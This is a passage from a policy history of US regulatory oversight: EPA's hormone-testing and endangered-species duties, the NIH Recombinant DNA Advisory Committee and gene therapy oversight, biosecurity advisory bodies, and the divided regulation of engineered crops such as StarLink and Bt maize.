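Another coalition sued in 2022. EPA published a new plan in October 2023, which prioritised human health and conventional pesticides, and the parties completed their settlement on December 12, 2024. Between September 30 and November 25 that year, EPA had demanded hormone data from the makers of 24 pesticides, all of which had shown a potential effect on oestrogen or male hormones, according to EPA (2025). EPA also committed to asking for hormone data on other conventional pesticides during their normal re-reviews, unless it already had enough.

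EPA's demands for data do not establish whether any of the 24 pesticides disrupts hormones in people. The manufacturers may run new studies, cite old ones or ask EPA to waive the request. EPA lists the date of each demand and when the answers are due on a public web page, which it was still updating in March 2026. In June 2025 it revised its procedures for companies to share the cost of tests and challenge an order, according to *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report* by Prero, Culleen and colleagues.

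EPA is nevertheless more likely to keep the later settlement. The 2001 promises depended on research that nobody could schedule with confidence. The later settlement calls for letters, which EPA can send whenever it chooses, and the plaintiffs can check a public page to see whether it has sent them.

### How EPA is supposed to consult on endangered species

Two outside wildlife agencies monitor EPA. The Fish and Wildlife Service is responsible for most protected species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service for marine species and for fish such as salmon that migrate between the sea and rivers. The law forbids EPA from registering a pesticide that is likely to threaten a protected species' survival or destroy its critical habitat.

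EPA first determines whether a pesticide may affect any protected species or its habitat. If not, the process ends. If so, EPA judges whether the pesticide is likely to harm even one animal or plant. When EPA considers harm unlikely, the wildlife agencies must agree. When it considers harm likely, formal consultation begins, and the agencies write a biological opinion on whether the pesticide threatens the species as a whole. If it does, they propose changes that would avoid the danger, such as keeping the product out of certain areas, and EPA can put these on the label.

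These steps are much harder for a pesticide than for a bridge, which stands in one known place. Millions of people may use a pesticide on different crops and at different rates, and the United States has more than 1,600 protected species. In its April 2022 workplan, EPA estimated that the whole process takes at least four years for one pesticide and has occasionally taken 15. The Fish and Wildlife Service did not complete its first nationwide opinion on a pesticide, the insecticide malathion, until 2022.

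For decades EPA mostly skipped consulting the wildlife agencies under the Endangered Species Act. It registered more than 1,000 pesticide ingredients and thousands of uses, and met its duty under the Act for less than 5 percent of those actions. The wildlife agencies had a strong power but seldom got to use it, because the process starts with EPA.

Groups that objected had to go to court. The most explicit account of EPA's reasons is in the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Center for Biological Diversity v. EPA* (2022), a case about five ingredients that EPA had registered without the required consultation. The court recorded that EPA was concentrating on older products, which it believed to be more toxic. EPA did not want to hold back new ingredients in the meantime, because it assumed they would compete with riskier ones.

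The argument is a serious one, since DDT's defenders were right that banning one pesticide can increase the use of a more poisonous one. The same court accepted a version of it in 2017, finding that EPA had broken the law over another pesticide but leaving the product on sale because EPA had classed it as a reduced risk. If EPA applied the argument as a general policy, though, it would be assuming the answer to the question that consultation is meant to settle, because a new insecticide can be safer for the person spraying it but worse for a rare butterfly.

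### What the lawsuits achieved

By April 2022 EPA had faced more than 20 lawsuits over its species duty, and these largely decided which pesticides it assessed. It had agreed to assess 18 pesticides over the following six years, the most it thought it could manage. EPA (2022) put the number of ingredients with enforceable deadlines or pending lawsuits at more than 50, and expected the work to last beyond 2040. That work would still cover less than 5 percent of the decisions in the next decade that triggered the duty. *FIFRA & Endangered Species Act* (2024), an internal EPA briefing for the next president's transition team, still described the agency's species priorities as set almost entirely by settlements and court deadlines.

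Lawsuits did produce protections. One of the five disputed ingredients was cuprous iodide, a preservative for materials such as carpets and plastics. After the suit, EPA prohibited uses of it that endangered aquatic life, then concluded that the remaining uses would not affect protected species. The remedy was slower for the other four ingredients. EPA registered them in 2015 and 2016, the parties settled at the end of 2020, and the court approved the settlement in December 2022. EPA had to complete two assessments by September 2025 and the other two by September 2027, roughly nine to twelve years after the products went on sale. These deadlines were also weaker than ordinary court orders, because if EPA missed one, the groups would have to obtain a further order, and only a breach of that order could put EPA in contempt.

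Suing over one pesticide at a time may also leave a protected species no better off, because farmers can switch from a newly restricted insecticide to a similar one without limits. Court deadlines also rarely match EPA's re-review schedule, so the agency may study the same chemical twice. Still, most of the consultations that lawsuits forced have concerned widely used pesticides that affect many species, so the plaintiffs have not chosen their targets at random.

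The staffing figures suggest that lawsuits mostly changed the order of the work, since a judge can give one assessment priority but cannot supply more biologists. EPA estimated that the species assessment for one pesticide takes three or four full-time employees, about twice as many as an ordinary ecological assessment, and that its pesticide office needed 34 to meet its commitments from litigation. It warned that another court deadline could undermine its other species work.

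### The 2022 workplan and the position in 2026

The workplan was EPA's attempt to stop the courts from setting its agenda. It gave top priority to pesticides with court deadlines and to new conventional ingredients. EPA had announced in January 2022 that it would assess these new ingredients for effects on endangered species before registering them. Older conventional pesticides came next, followed by new uses of existing products and most other decisions. EPA expected the species assessments to more than double the work on each new conventional ingredient, but it handles only about ten a year.

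In a larger change, EPA stopped treating every chemical separately and wrote strategies for whole classes of pesticide, with a common menu of measures that reduce spray drift and runoff. Each measure earns points, and the label can require farmers to reach a certain total. Extra limits apply in mapped areas where vulnerable species live. EPA also predicts whether the wildlife agencies would find that a pesticide threatens a species, and adds protections before they have finished consulting. This gets restrictions onto labels years earlier, but until the consultation ends, EPA is doing a job meant for outside agencies.

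According to Prero and colleagues, EPA finalised its insecticide strategy in April 2025, adding to an existing one for herbicides. It also imposed new limits on the insecticides methomyl and carbaryl after the wildlife agencies issued their opinions. The fungicide strategy, the last of the class-wide plans, was due to become final in November 2026 and would complete the commitments EPA made to settle a lawsuit from 2011. The courts therefore played a part in the move to class-wide rules as well as in the individual assessments.

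Congress has meanwhile put a small part of the species duty into the fee law. The 2022 renewal required guidance on how companies should take endangered species into account, and EPA (2025) issued the guidance for antimicrobials on 31 December 2025. Writing guidance is much easier than assessing a pesticide, so its publication is only weak evidence that a clause in the fee law would get the assessments done too. In March 2026, Messina (2026) told state pesticide officials that the pesticide programme's priorities included mapping the areas where species need protection and reducing the backlog of applications.

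### Did the fee deadlines cause the neglect?

The timing suggests that the fees did not start EPA's neglect of these duties. EPA had already skipped endangered species consultations for decades when Congress introduced the fees, and it had missed the start date for hormone testing five years earlier.

The deadlines could still have prolonged the neglect, and for endangered species there is direct evidence that they did. In the workplan, EPA wrote that it could not meet all its species duties at once while also meeting the legal deadlines for its licensing decisions. EPA had a reason to stress this conflict, since it was asking for 10 more staff, but it had already put licensing first in 2015 and 2016, when it registered new ingredients without waiting for the species review.

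A general shortage of staff is the main rival explanation, and it certainly contributed. The pesticide programme shrank from 808 full-time staff in 2005 to 603 in 2021. EPA estimated that re-reviewing one conventional pesticide, including the species work, takes 8.5 full-time employees. If each works on it for a year, reviewing 400 such pesticides on a 15-year cycle would occupy about 227 people, more than a third of the 2021 workforce. EPA also could not have solved the problem by moving licensing staff to species work, because new ecologists need several years of training before they can do these assessments alone.

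But a staff shortage alone should have slowed all the work in a similar way, and it did not. EPA decided applications late when it lacked the staff for them, but it usually registered products without a species review when it lacked the staff to do one. The fee deadlines probably contributed to that difference, but so did the applicants' interest in quick decisions, which they would have had even without paying fees. In practice, EPA put approving products ahead of both long-run duties, and competition with present harms, such as farmworker poisonings, mattered much less.

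Fees explain the hormone programme's record less well. The programme had its own money, some of which could have paid for more staff, and its managers declined to order tests that their scientists had recommended. Leaders did not want the programme and its tests took a decade to develop, which is enough to explain its record without pointing to deadlines for other work.

Both duties still depend on deadlines that could change. The fee law expires in September 2027, and Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that advises pesticide companies, expected negotiations over its replacement to begin in 2026. EPA was supposed to make final decisions by the re-review deadline of October 1, 2026, which would have forced it to deal with hormone disruption and endangered species. *The Farm Bill Deal Is Still a Chemical Industry Wish List* (2026), an opinion article in Common Dreams, reported in December that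 a farm bill then before Congress would delay the reviews until 2031 and hold up protections for endangered species.

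## The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee: a body created for hypothetical hazards

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974 to deal with a danger that nobody had observed. Unlike EPA's pesticide staff, who had to fit their long-run duties around a queue of licence applications, the committee began with no queue, and it had almost no injuries to attend to in its first ten years. It then took on oversight of experiments in patients, where the harms were no longer hypothetical.

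### What scientists feared in 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from one organism to the DNA of another. They usually grow it inside bacteria, which copy the added gene each time they divide. Researchers first reported the technique in 1972. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that they feared an accidental change might turn a harmless organism into the cause of a highly infectious disease. Some also worried that altered viruses could cause cancer, and the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014) notes that several leading researchers held back their own work for that reason.

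Researchers themselves raised the alarm. In 1973 those attending a specialist conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks, and the academy appointed a panel under Paul Berg of Stanford University. In July 1974 the panel published a letter in *Science*, *Nature* and the academy's own journal, asking scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments voluntarily and NIH to set up an advisory committee to write safety guidelines. The panel also called for an international conference, which met in February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. The 150 attendees, from 15 countries, concluded that most experiments could go ahead with suitable precautions. NIH's new committee first met the day after the conference ended.

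NIH had good reasons to act before anyone was hurt. The people asking for rules understood the work best, and NIH paid for much of it, so it could attach conditions to its grants without a new law. Waiting for evidence would also have been a bad way to learn about this hazard, because bacteria reproduce and nobody can recall them once they spread.

### Guidelines that matched containment to conjecture

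NIH issued the committee's guidelines in June 1976. They banned some experiments and set levels of physical and biological containment for each of the others (Talbot, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*).

Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory was much like a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations, and P3 kept air flowing into the room. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. Biological containment, an idea that came out of Asilomar, relied on organisms that could barely survive outside the laboratory. Its lowest level used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. The two higher levels required weakened versions of K-12, and the committee had to approve data showing how poorly they survived.

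The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more containment it needed. Nobody had yet fallen ill, so experts ranked experiments by how much they worried about them. Each university also needed a biosafety committee to apply the rules, so that NIH did not have to inspect thousands of laboratories itself.

### Relaxing the rules

Evidence began to change the rankings within a year. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. In December 1978 NIH issued a major revision of its guidelines that lowered containment for most experiments and exempted those it considered least hazardous. It lowered the requirements again in January and November 1980. In July 1981 it exempted work with K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies.

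In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee debated versions of this proposal until February 1982, when it voted 17 to 3 for simpler rules that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

A procedure that NIH added in 1978 made the rules easy to change. Anyone could propose an amendment, which NIH published at least 30 days before a committee meeting. The committee discussed it in public and voted, and an NIH official made the final decision. NIH amended the guidelines about every three months between 1978 and 1982. The earlier process was less formal but slower. Under it, the 1978 revision took about a year and a half, filled 136 pages of the Federal Register in draft, and involved a public hearing and 170 written responses.

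The NIH guidelines were never a regulation. Some officials in NIH's parent department had wanted them to be, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014). A regulation would have exposed each change to the kind of lawsuit that overturned OSHA's emergency pesticide standard in 1974. NIH instead enforced the guidelines through its grants, and other federal agencies that funded the research adopted them too.

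This arrangement was weak because it covered only institutions that took federal money. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, some of which would have extended the rules to industry, and more than 100 witnesses testified. None reached the floor of either chamber. Most companies complied anyway, and 51 had registered their biosafety committees with NIH by 1983. They had a reason to, since ignoring the guidelines might have revived the demand for a law. But the threat of losing a grant did not stop everyone. In 1980 an American investigator went to Italy and Israel to carry out the first gene transfer experiments on patients without the committee's oversight, and NIH barred the investigator from funding only after the experiments had taken place.

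### From laboratory bacteria to patients

By 1982 the committee's original work was running out, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a history of NIH's reviews. That year a presidential commission on medical ethics published *Splicing Life*, which suggested that the committee start reviewing plans to put recombinant DNA into people. The committee agreed in 1983 to help NIH respond. Its gene therapy subcommittee, chaired by an ethicist, published more than 100 questions for researchers in 1985, three years before there was a trial for it to review.

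In the new work, a patient in a trial could be injured within days, and doctors would be there to see it. The committee still faced unknown risks from new treatments, but it now also had to track deaths and illnesses that had already happened.

The first request was for a study in cancer patients that used an added gene only to track cells. The researchers at first resisted supplying the safety data that the committee wanted, because they feared this would hurt their chances of publishing it. One of them recalls in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that the committee split in 1988 and the NIH director refused to proceed on a divided vote. After the researchers provided more data, the committee approved the study 13 to 0, with one abstention. The biotechnology critic Jeremy Rifkin then sued over the review process, delaying the first treatment until May 1989.

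In 1990 NIH approved its first gene therapy trial, meaning one intended to treat the patient. Every proposal then went through the subcommittee, the full committee and finally the NIH director. This gave the committee something close to a veto, although the director gave formal approval. The FDA also reviewed the trials under its power over new drugs, and an ethics board and a biosafety committee at each hospital or university reviewed them locally.

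Proposals soon multiplied, and many closely resembled trials that the committee had already approved. NIH merged the subcommittee into the full committee in 1992, allowed written reviews between meetings for single patients in 1993, and did the same for low-risk types of trial in 1994. From 1995, trials that neither used a new way of delivering genes nor targeted a new disease needed only FDA approval. The committee had likewise stopped reviewing laboratory experiments as they became familiar.

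### How the committee lost its power of approval

On July 8, 1996, the NIH director proposed to abolish the committee, hand all its approvals to the FDA, and set up a smaller advisory committee and regular policy conferences instead. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) summarises the 71 written responses, of which 41 opposed abolition and 20 supported it. Opponents valued the committee as the one place where the public could watch experts argue about gene therapy.

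Responses were almost evenly divided on ending the approval power, with 24 against and 23 in favour. All 11 industry responses supported ending it, while all six from patient and consumer groups were opposed. The NIH director had a fair legal point, because Congress had given authority over such trials to the FDA and never to NIH. The director also worried that the public took a safety approval from NIH as an endorsement of the science, which in some early trials was poor. Some opponents replied that the FDA did not routinely weigh ethical questions, and that it could ignore the committee's advice if NIH could no longer withhold approval.

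NIH kept the committee but proposed cutting it from 25 members to 15 and ending its power to approve trials. The change took effect in 1997. As an outside monitor, the committee could still comment on trials but no longer block them, and researchers at NIH-funded institutions still had to submit their plans.

### Jesse Gelsinger and the missing reports

In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona with a liver enzyme deficiency, died days after an injection in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Steinbrook explains in a textbook chapter on the case that people with a partial deficiency could manage it with a low-protein diet and medicines, though the regime was hard to follow and only partly effective. The illness was therefore an unlikely explanation for his death.

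NIH already required institutions it funded to immediately report every serious adverse event in a gene therapy trial, meaning any death or grave illness, whether or not the treatment caused it. After Gelsinger's death, NIH received many overdue reports. According to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*, they brought the total to 691 serious adverse events, 652 of which NIH had not seen before.

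These figures measure a failure of reporting and are a poor guide to how dangerous gene therapy was. Many of the late reports did not explain the causes of death, and some patients may have died of the diseases for which they sought treatment. But with so few of the reports, the committee could not have distinguished harm caused by the treatment from harm caused by disease. Some companies and researchers had also begun to mark adverse events as confidential, which kept them from a committee that met in public, according to *NIH: Report all adverse events in gene studies*.

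NIH's failure to check whether researchers were reporting was a bigger problem than the committee's loss of approval power two years earlier. The duty to report was older than the 1997 change and survived it, and NIH could still have withheld grants from institutions that ignored it. The change did remove an obvious way to punish missing reports, since the committee could no longer refuse to approve a researcher's next trial. Investigators also found that the FDA had failed to share information properly with NIH, which is roughly what opponents of the 1996 plan had feared.

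The committee existed to examine what was new, and each reform since 1992 had narrowed its attention further towards novel trials. This focus may also have crowded out attention to deaths and illnesses in routine trials, which the committee had largely stopped reviewing. Nobody at NIH was chasing reports from those trials.

Both agencies tightened their systems afterwards. In 2000 the FDA announced a plan to monitor gene therapy trials more closely, and NIH moved the committee's public review ahead of the local boards' decisions so that the boards could use its advice. An NIH working group set out further changes in *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000). Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that some committee members still resisted new reporting standards. NIH and the FDA opened a public database of trials in 2004. A group of the committee's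 clinicians also began to meet quarterly to look for patterns in adverse events across all trials, which no single hospital could do with only its own patients.

The FDA kept the power to stop trials. In 2003 it suspended trials that used one class of virus to alter blood stem cells, then eased the restriction later that year.

### From case review to a general advisory body

By 2013 the committee was selecting as few as 20 percent of proposed trials for public discussion. NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government on health, whether it still needed the committee to review individual trials. In *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014), the institute concluded that, except in unusual cases, the reviews now added little to what other bodies could provide.

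The institute recommended public review only if other regulators could not review the trial adequately and the trial raised at least one of three problems: a gene, carrier or delivery method new to humans, safety data from an unproven laboratory model, or possible toxic effects that were not widely known. The NIH director, rather than the committee, would choose the cases and could add others that raised serious social or ethical concerns. The institute noted that Britain had already moved most of its own gene therapy committee's duties to other review groups, and that drug developers there reported faster reviews with no effect on patient safety. Those developers stood to gain from that conclusion, so their reports are weak evidence on safety.

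According to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, NIH adopted the idea in 2016 by letting local ethics and biosafety boards decide which trials needed the committee. In 2019 it replaced the committee with the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC). NExTRAC advises on whole fields when NIH asks, and has issued reports on subjects such as gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. It does not approve trials. The charter in NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* lists its annual cost as about $420,000, including less than one full-time staff position.

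In May 2025, members of the successor committee learned by email that NIH was closing it, according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* dates the closure to June, gives cost-cutting as the official reason, and counts 75 health department committees that the administration ended that year. NIH re-established the committee in a September 2025 notice, and it met on September 29 to consider its report on involving the public in research. Its members understood that this meeting would be the last. NIH has since published the report. The charter it filed that September runs until September 2027, but there is no sign that the committee is working.

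The guidelines have outlasted the committee that wrote them. In August 2026, NIH published a draft policy on biohazard research that would replace the guidelines, and accepted comments on it until October 19, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

### Deliberate misuse

The Asilomar conference dealt with accidents and set aside deliberate misuse. The guidelines inherited that limit. Containment depends on scientists wanting to keep an organism inside the laboratory, so it does not stop someone who wants to release it. In June 1982 the committee decided against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, reasoning that the 1972 treaty banning such weapons was already broad enough. This was a sensible reading of the treaty, but it left no part of NIH responsible for considering misuse.

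In 2004 the government gave that job to a separate body, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board advises federal agencies on dual use research, which is meant to do good but which others could use to cause harm. Like NExTRAC, it can only advise, and it takes up issues when the government asks. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* puts the board's yearly cost at about $190,000 and its staff support at a fifth of one person's time.

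The board's advice has fed into a series of policies on research that could make dangerous microbes more dangerous, known as gain-of-function research. In 2014 the White House began to reassess this work and made the board its official adviser. The policies that followed stand as follows:

| Date | Policy | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | White House guidance telling departments how to review proposals involving potential pandemic pathogens | Replaced in July 2026 |
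| 2024 | One policy covering dual use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Replaced in July 2026 |
| May 2025 | Executive order calling for stricter limits on "dangerous gain-of-function research" | In force, and the basis of the July 2026 policy |
| July 2026 | Ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for certain research abroad | In force, with the details left to each agency |

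The 2025 order set deadlines for new restrictions, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed with no new restrictions in place. NIH had meanwhile paused projects that it thought might fall under the order. The White House science office approved the new policy on July 20, 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, requires researchers, institutions and funding agencies each to certify that a project falls outside the banned categories before work can proceed. An independent review body will judge potentially dangerous cases.

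NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave the government 90 days to set up that body and agencies 120 days to publish their own guidance. If those periods began when the policy was approved, they ended in mid-October and mid-November. NIH kept the flagged projects on hold until the body and the guidance were both in place. Butler Snow's *new federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research* explains that the older policies relied mainly on lists of regulated pathogens, whereas the new one is based on a project's possible consequences. That makes the new policy harder to evade, but it also makes it harder for scientists to know in advance whether a project is legal to fund. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) objected that the ban could leave the country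 less prepared for outbreaks.

The board has been almost idle while the government rewrote these rules. In September 2026 NIH listed five voting members out of a possible 25, and no meeting since November 2024. The board's 2024 charter was due to lapse in April 2026 unless the government renewed it, although a statute requires the board to exist. It had not finished its assignment to advise on computer models, including AI, that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to follow that subject. Such a group can use classified information more easily than a public board can, but outsiders will probably see less of its work.

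### Did the committee succeed, or was the hazard small?

In 1983 Talbot wrote that researchers had made millions of recombinant organisms in thousands of laboratories over ten years, and that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Talbot was deputy director of the NIH institute whose head by then made the final decisions on the guidelines, and so had an interest in the result. But a single outbreak would have disproved the claim, and nobody pointed to one.

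The clean record could mean that containment prevented accidents or that there was little to prevent. The second explanation fits better with what happened after 1981, when NIH exempted most of the research from its rules and no trouble followed. Participants in the Falmouth workshop had also based their conclusion on what scientists knew about the bacterium, not on the absence of accidents.

This reasoning applies to the common experiments with K-12, but much less to riskier work, such as experiments with dangerous microbes, which stayed under stricter rules. Containment may have contributed to the clean record of that work, but it is impossible to tell how much.

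If the hazard was mostly small, scientists had spent time and money on precautions they did not need, and by 1978 NIH itself had found the rules needlessly restrictive. The burden seems modest, however. The committee approved industrial production of human insulin and growth hormone within a few years, and without the guidelines the alternative might have been worse than a few years of extra care. Some of the bills before Congress in 1977 would have stopped all the research until someone had assessed the risk. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did halt the higher-containment work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months. A board of residents with no background in the subject then heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended letting the work resume, largely because it could adopt NIH's rules.

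The committee's main achievement was giving up its powers as the evidence came in, which regulators seldom do. This was easier because its members were mostly scientists who wanted the research to go ahead, so they lost nothing by dropping a rule. The same membership could have been a weakness if the evidence had shown that the research was dangerous. The committee never had to tighten its rules against the wishes of the scientists it oversaw, so its years overseeing laboratory research do not show whether it could have handled a real hazard. The closest test came with gene therapy, where the injuries were real and most researchers did not report them.

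## Genetically engineered crops: oversight divided by product

The NIH guidelines governed experiments, mostly in laboratories. By the mid-1980s companies wanted to plant engineered crops in open fields and sell the harvest, which raised questions about farming and food that NIH had no power to settle. The US government divided these questions among three agencies that already regulated plant pests, pesticides and food. This arrangement handled harms from a single product fairly well, but was less effective against harms that arose after a crop had left the seed company.

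### The framework of 1986

In the spring of 1984 a White House working group began to examine whether the laws for ordinary plants, pesticides and foods were adequate for engineered ones. It concluded that they mostly were, and the resulting *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (Office of Science and Technology Policy, 1986) relied entirely on existing statutes. The group argued that these statutes could protect the public sooner than a new law and would give companies more certainty. It also saw no practical way to write a single law for products ranging from medicines to seeds, and it did not want to hold back a young industry.

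A product's use determined which agency reviewed it. The FDA reviewed food. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, the part of the Department of Agriculture that controls plant pests (organisms that damage plants), reviewed plants. The EPA reviewed microbes that kill pests, and later extended its pesticide powers to crops that make their own insecticide. If a product fell under two agencies, one would lead. The agencies agreed to lend each other scientists and to aim for equally rigorous reviews.

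A committee of officials from the agencies was responsible for coordinating them. Hoffmann (1989) noted that the government had first proposed a board with powers of supervision and review, and that the committee had neither. Fogelman, another early critic, pointed out that Congress had designed none of the laws for biotechnology. The agencies' jurisdictions had overlaps and gaps, and applicants might pick whichever agency suited them.

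### StarLink's three reviews

StarLink maize carried a gene from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a soil bacterium whose proteins kill certain insects. The plant made one of these proteins, Cry9C, so it needed less spraying.

The Department of Agriculture assessed whether the plant could act as a pest. Its rules covered engineered plants that contained genetic material from a plant pest. Most did, because developers often used sequences from viruses or bacteria that infect plants. A developer needed the department's permission for field trials and then petitioned it to stop regulating the plant. Once the department agreed, farmers could grow and move the crop like any other maize. The EPA treated Cry9C as a pesticide and assessed its effects on people, wildlife and other insects. The FDA considered the rest of the plant, such as its nutrients, in a consultation that was voluntary for the company.

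EPA was the agency that hesitated, because Cry9C withstood heat and did not break down easily in the human gut, and so might cause allergies. In 1998 it approved StarLink for animal feed and industrial uses only and allowed none of it in human food, according to Segarra and Rawson's *StarLink™ Corn Controversy*. It relied on the company to keep the grain separate from the food supply. Farmers planted about 9,000 acres that year, nearly 248,000 in 1999 and 350,000 in 2000, which was less than half a percent of American maize.

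In September 2000 an environmental group found StarLink in taco shells, and food companies recalled one product after another. According to an account of the investigation by the CDC, the federal public health agency, the Department of Agriculture then pointed out that the grain trade routinely mixes maize after harvest. EPA's condition depended on StarLink being kept separate. The officials who wrote that condition worked in a different agency from those who knew most about how grain moves, and no agency was following the crop from the farm to the mill.

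The split made this mistake easier but not inevitable. Under the 1986 framework, the agencies were supposed to share staff in such cases, and a single agency might also have trusted the company's assurances.

StarLink caused large losses for such a small crop. Discover's *Genetically Altered Corn* reported that it might cost its manufacturer, Aventis, more than $1 billion. Corn exports and prices fell, and one farmer who had never planted StarLink told CBS News, in *The Starlink Nightmare*, that they had lost between $10,000 and $15,000 because of it.

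The damage to health is much less certain. CDC investigators concluded that 28 people had experienced apparent allergic reactions after eating maize products that may have contained Cry9C. Blood tests found no sign of an allergy to the protein, but EPA's outside scientists did not think the test was good enough to rule one out. Aventis gave up its registration and asked EPA to permit 20 parts per billion of the protein in food. EPA refused and stopped approving engineered crops for feed alone.

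### Refuges against resistant insects

Insects that feed on Bt maize year after year can evolve resistance to it. This hazard was speculative when the first Bt crops went on sale in the mid-1990s, because it would take years to appear and nobody knew how many. EPA acted early by making companies require their customers to plant a refuge, an area of ordinary maize where susceptible insects survive. In the main maize-growing states, the usual refuge for maize that killed corn borers was 20 percent of the crop.

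A simplified calculation shows how a refuge works. Suppose an insect survives on Bt maize only if it inherits two copies of a resistance gene, one from each parent. Let q be the share of the gene's copies in the population that confer resistance, and r the share of the crop planted as refuge. Everything in the refuge survives, but only a fraction q² of the insects on the Bt maize do. If the survivors mate at random, then in the next generation

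new q = (r·q + (1 − r)·q²) / (r + (1 − r)·q²)

Without a refuge the only survivors are resistant, and so are all their offspring. With a refuge, a rare resistant moth will almost certainly mate with a susceptible one, and their young inherit a single copy and die on the Bt maize. This works only if the plant makes enough toxin to kill insects with one copy. Starting from one resistant copy in a thousand, the results are:

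| Refuge | Insects with one copy that survive on Bt maize | Resistant copies after one generation | Generations until they pass 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 percent | 1 |
| 5 percent | None | 0.102 percent | About 57 |
| 20 percent | None | 0.1004 percent | About 250 |
| 20 percent | 30 percent | 0.22 percent | 6 |

The last row resembles what happened with the western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat maize roots. A much larger share of larvae survived on the Bt maize sold against it from 2003 than on the maize sold against corn borers, and resistant beetles were found in Iowa fields by 2009. Corn borers in the main maize states stayed susceptible for more than two decades. Refuges probably helped, but the high dose of toxin and farmers' compliance, which EPA could enforce only through the seed companies, also mattered.

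EPA managed the slow hazard of insect resistance even though it had delayed hormone tests and work on endangered species. The licence seems to explain the difference. EPA approved Bt crops for limited periods and made refuges a condition, so companies had to manage resistance to keep selling them. Companies also risked losing their own product if resistance spread, and organic farmers, who spray Bt, wanted to protect it too. Scientists could measure progress by collecting insects and testing them. Few of EPA's other long-run duties had any of these advantages.

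### Herbicide-resistant weeds

Engineers also made crops that survive herbicides. From 1996 American farmers could buy soybeans that tolerate glyphosate, which kills most other plants, so they could spray a whole field after the crop had come up. Many came to rely on glyphosate alone. Spraying the same chemical every year favours the few weeds that survive it, much as Bt maize favours resistant insects. By 2000 farmers in Delaware had resistant horseweed, and within a few years Georgia's cotton growers had resistant Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing weed that some of them had to pull up by hand.

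No agency treated these weeds as its responsibility. Once the Department of Agriculture had decided that the soybeans were not plant pests, it had no say in how farmers grew them. The FDA was concerned only with the food. The EPA licensed glyphosate for use on the new crops, but its reviews focused on whether the chemical would poison people or wildlife. Nobody had engineered the weeds or was selling them, so they never came up for approval.

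EPA could have done more about herbicide resistance. Pesticide law requires it to weigh economic and environmental costs, and from 2014 it attached resistance conditions to new herbicides for engineered crops. For most of the preceding two decades it had the means to act, and its own refuge rules offered a model. It had reasons to hold back besides the division of work between agencies. Weeds had evolved resistance to other herbicides long before genetic engineering, some scientists expected them not to evolve resistance to glyphosate, and farmers who overspray bear much of the resulting loss themselves. But resistant seed and pollen also spread to neighbours who did not overspray, which is the usual argument for a rule.

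The Department of Agriculture might also have used its power over noxious weeds, granted by a law passed in 2000. Congress defined such weeds broadly enough to include plants that damage crops indirectly, but the department kept this power separate from its rules on engineered plants. Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions of US Department of Agriculture* explains that, under those rules, an engineered plant counted as a noxious weed only if its ordinary counterpart did, and ordinary soybeans do not.

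### The 2024 ruling

The US Department of Agriculture announced in 2004 that it would revisit its rules for engineered organisms and proposed a new rule in 2008, but it did not adopt a final one until May 2020, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024). The final rule exempted plants whose changes conventional breeding could also have produced, and it left the regulation of noxious weeds unchanged. Farm and food-safety groups sued, and the court struck the rule down on December 2, 2024. ISAAA's *US Court Overturns USDA Ruling on Genetically Engineered Plants* (2024) reported that the judge found "significant errors" on both points and that at least 99 plants had been exempted by then.

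The department said on December 19 that it would return to its earlier system, according to Morrison Foerster's *An Insecure Future* (2024). APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* lists when the agency restarted each procedure, from permits on January 8, 2025, to petitions on March 3. Decisions the agency had already made under the 2020 rule stayed valid.

Returning to the older rules did not close the gap over weeds. The court had faulted the newer rules for leaving out noxious weeds, but the older rules are also based on plant pests and leave noxious weeds to a separate regulation. Closing the gap would require a new rule, and the last attempt took 16 years.

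### How much harm to health?

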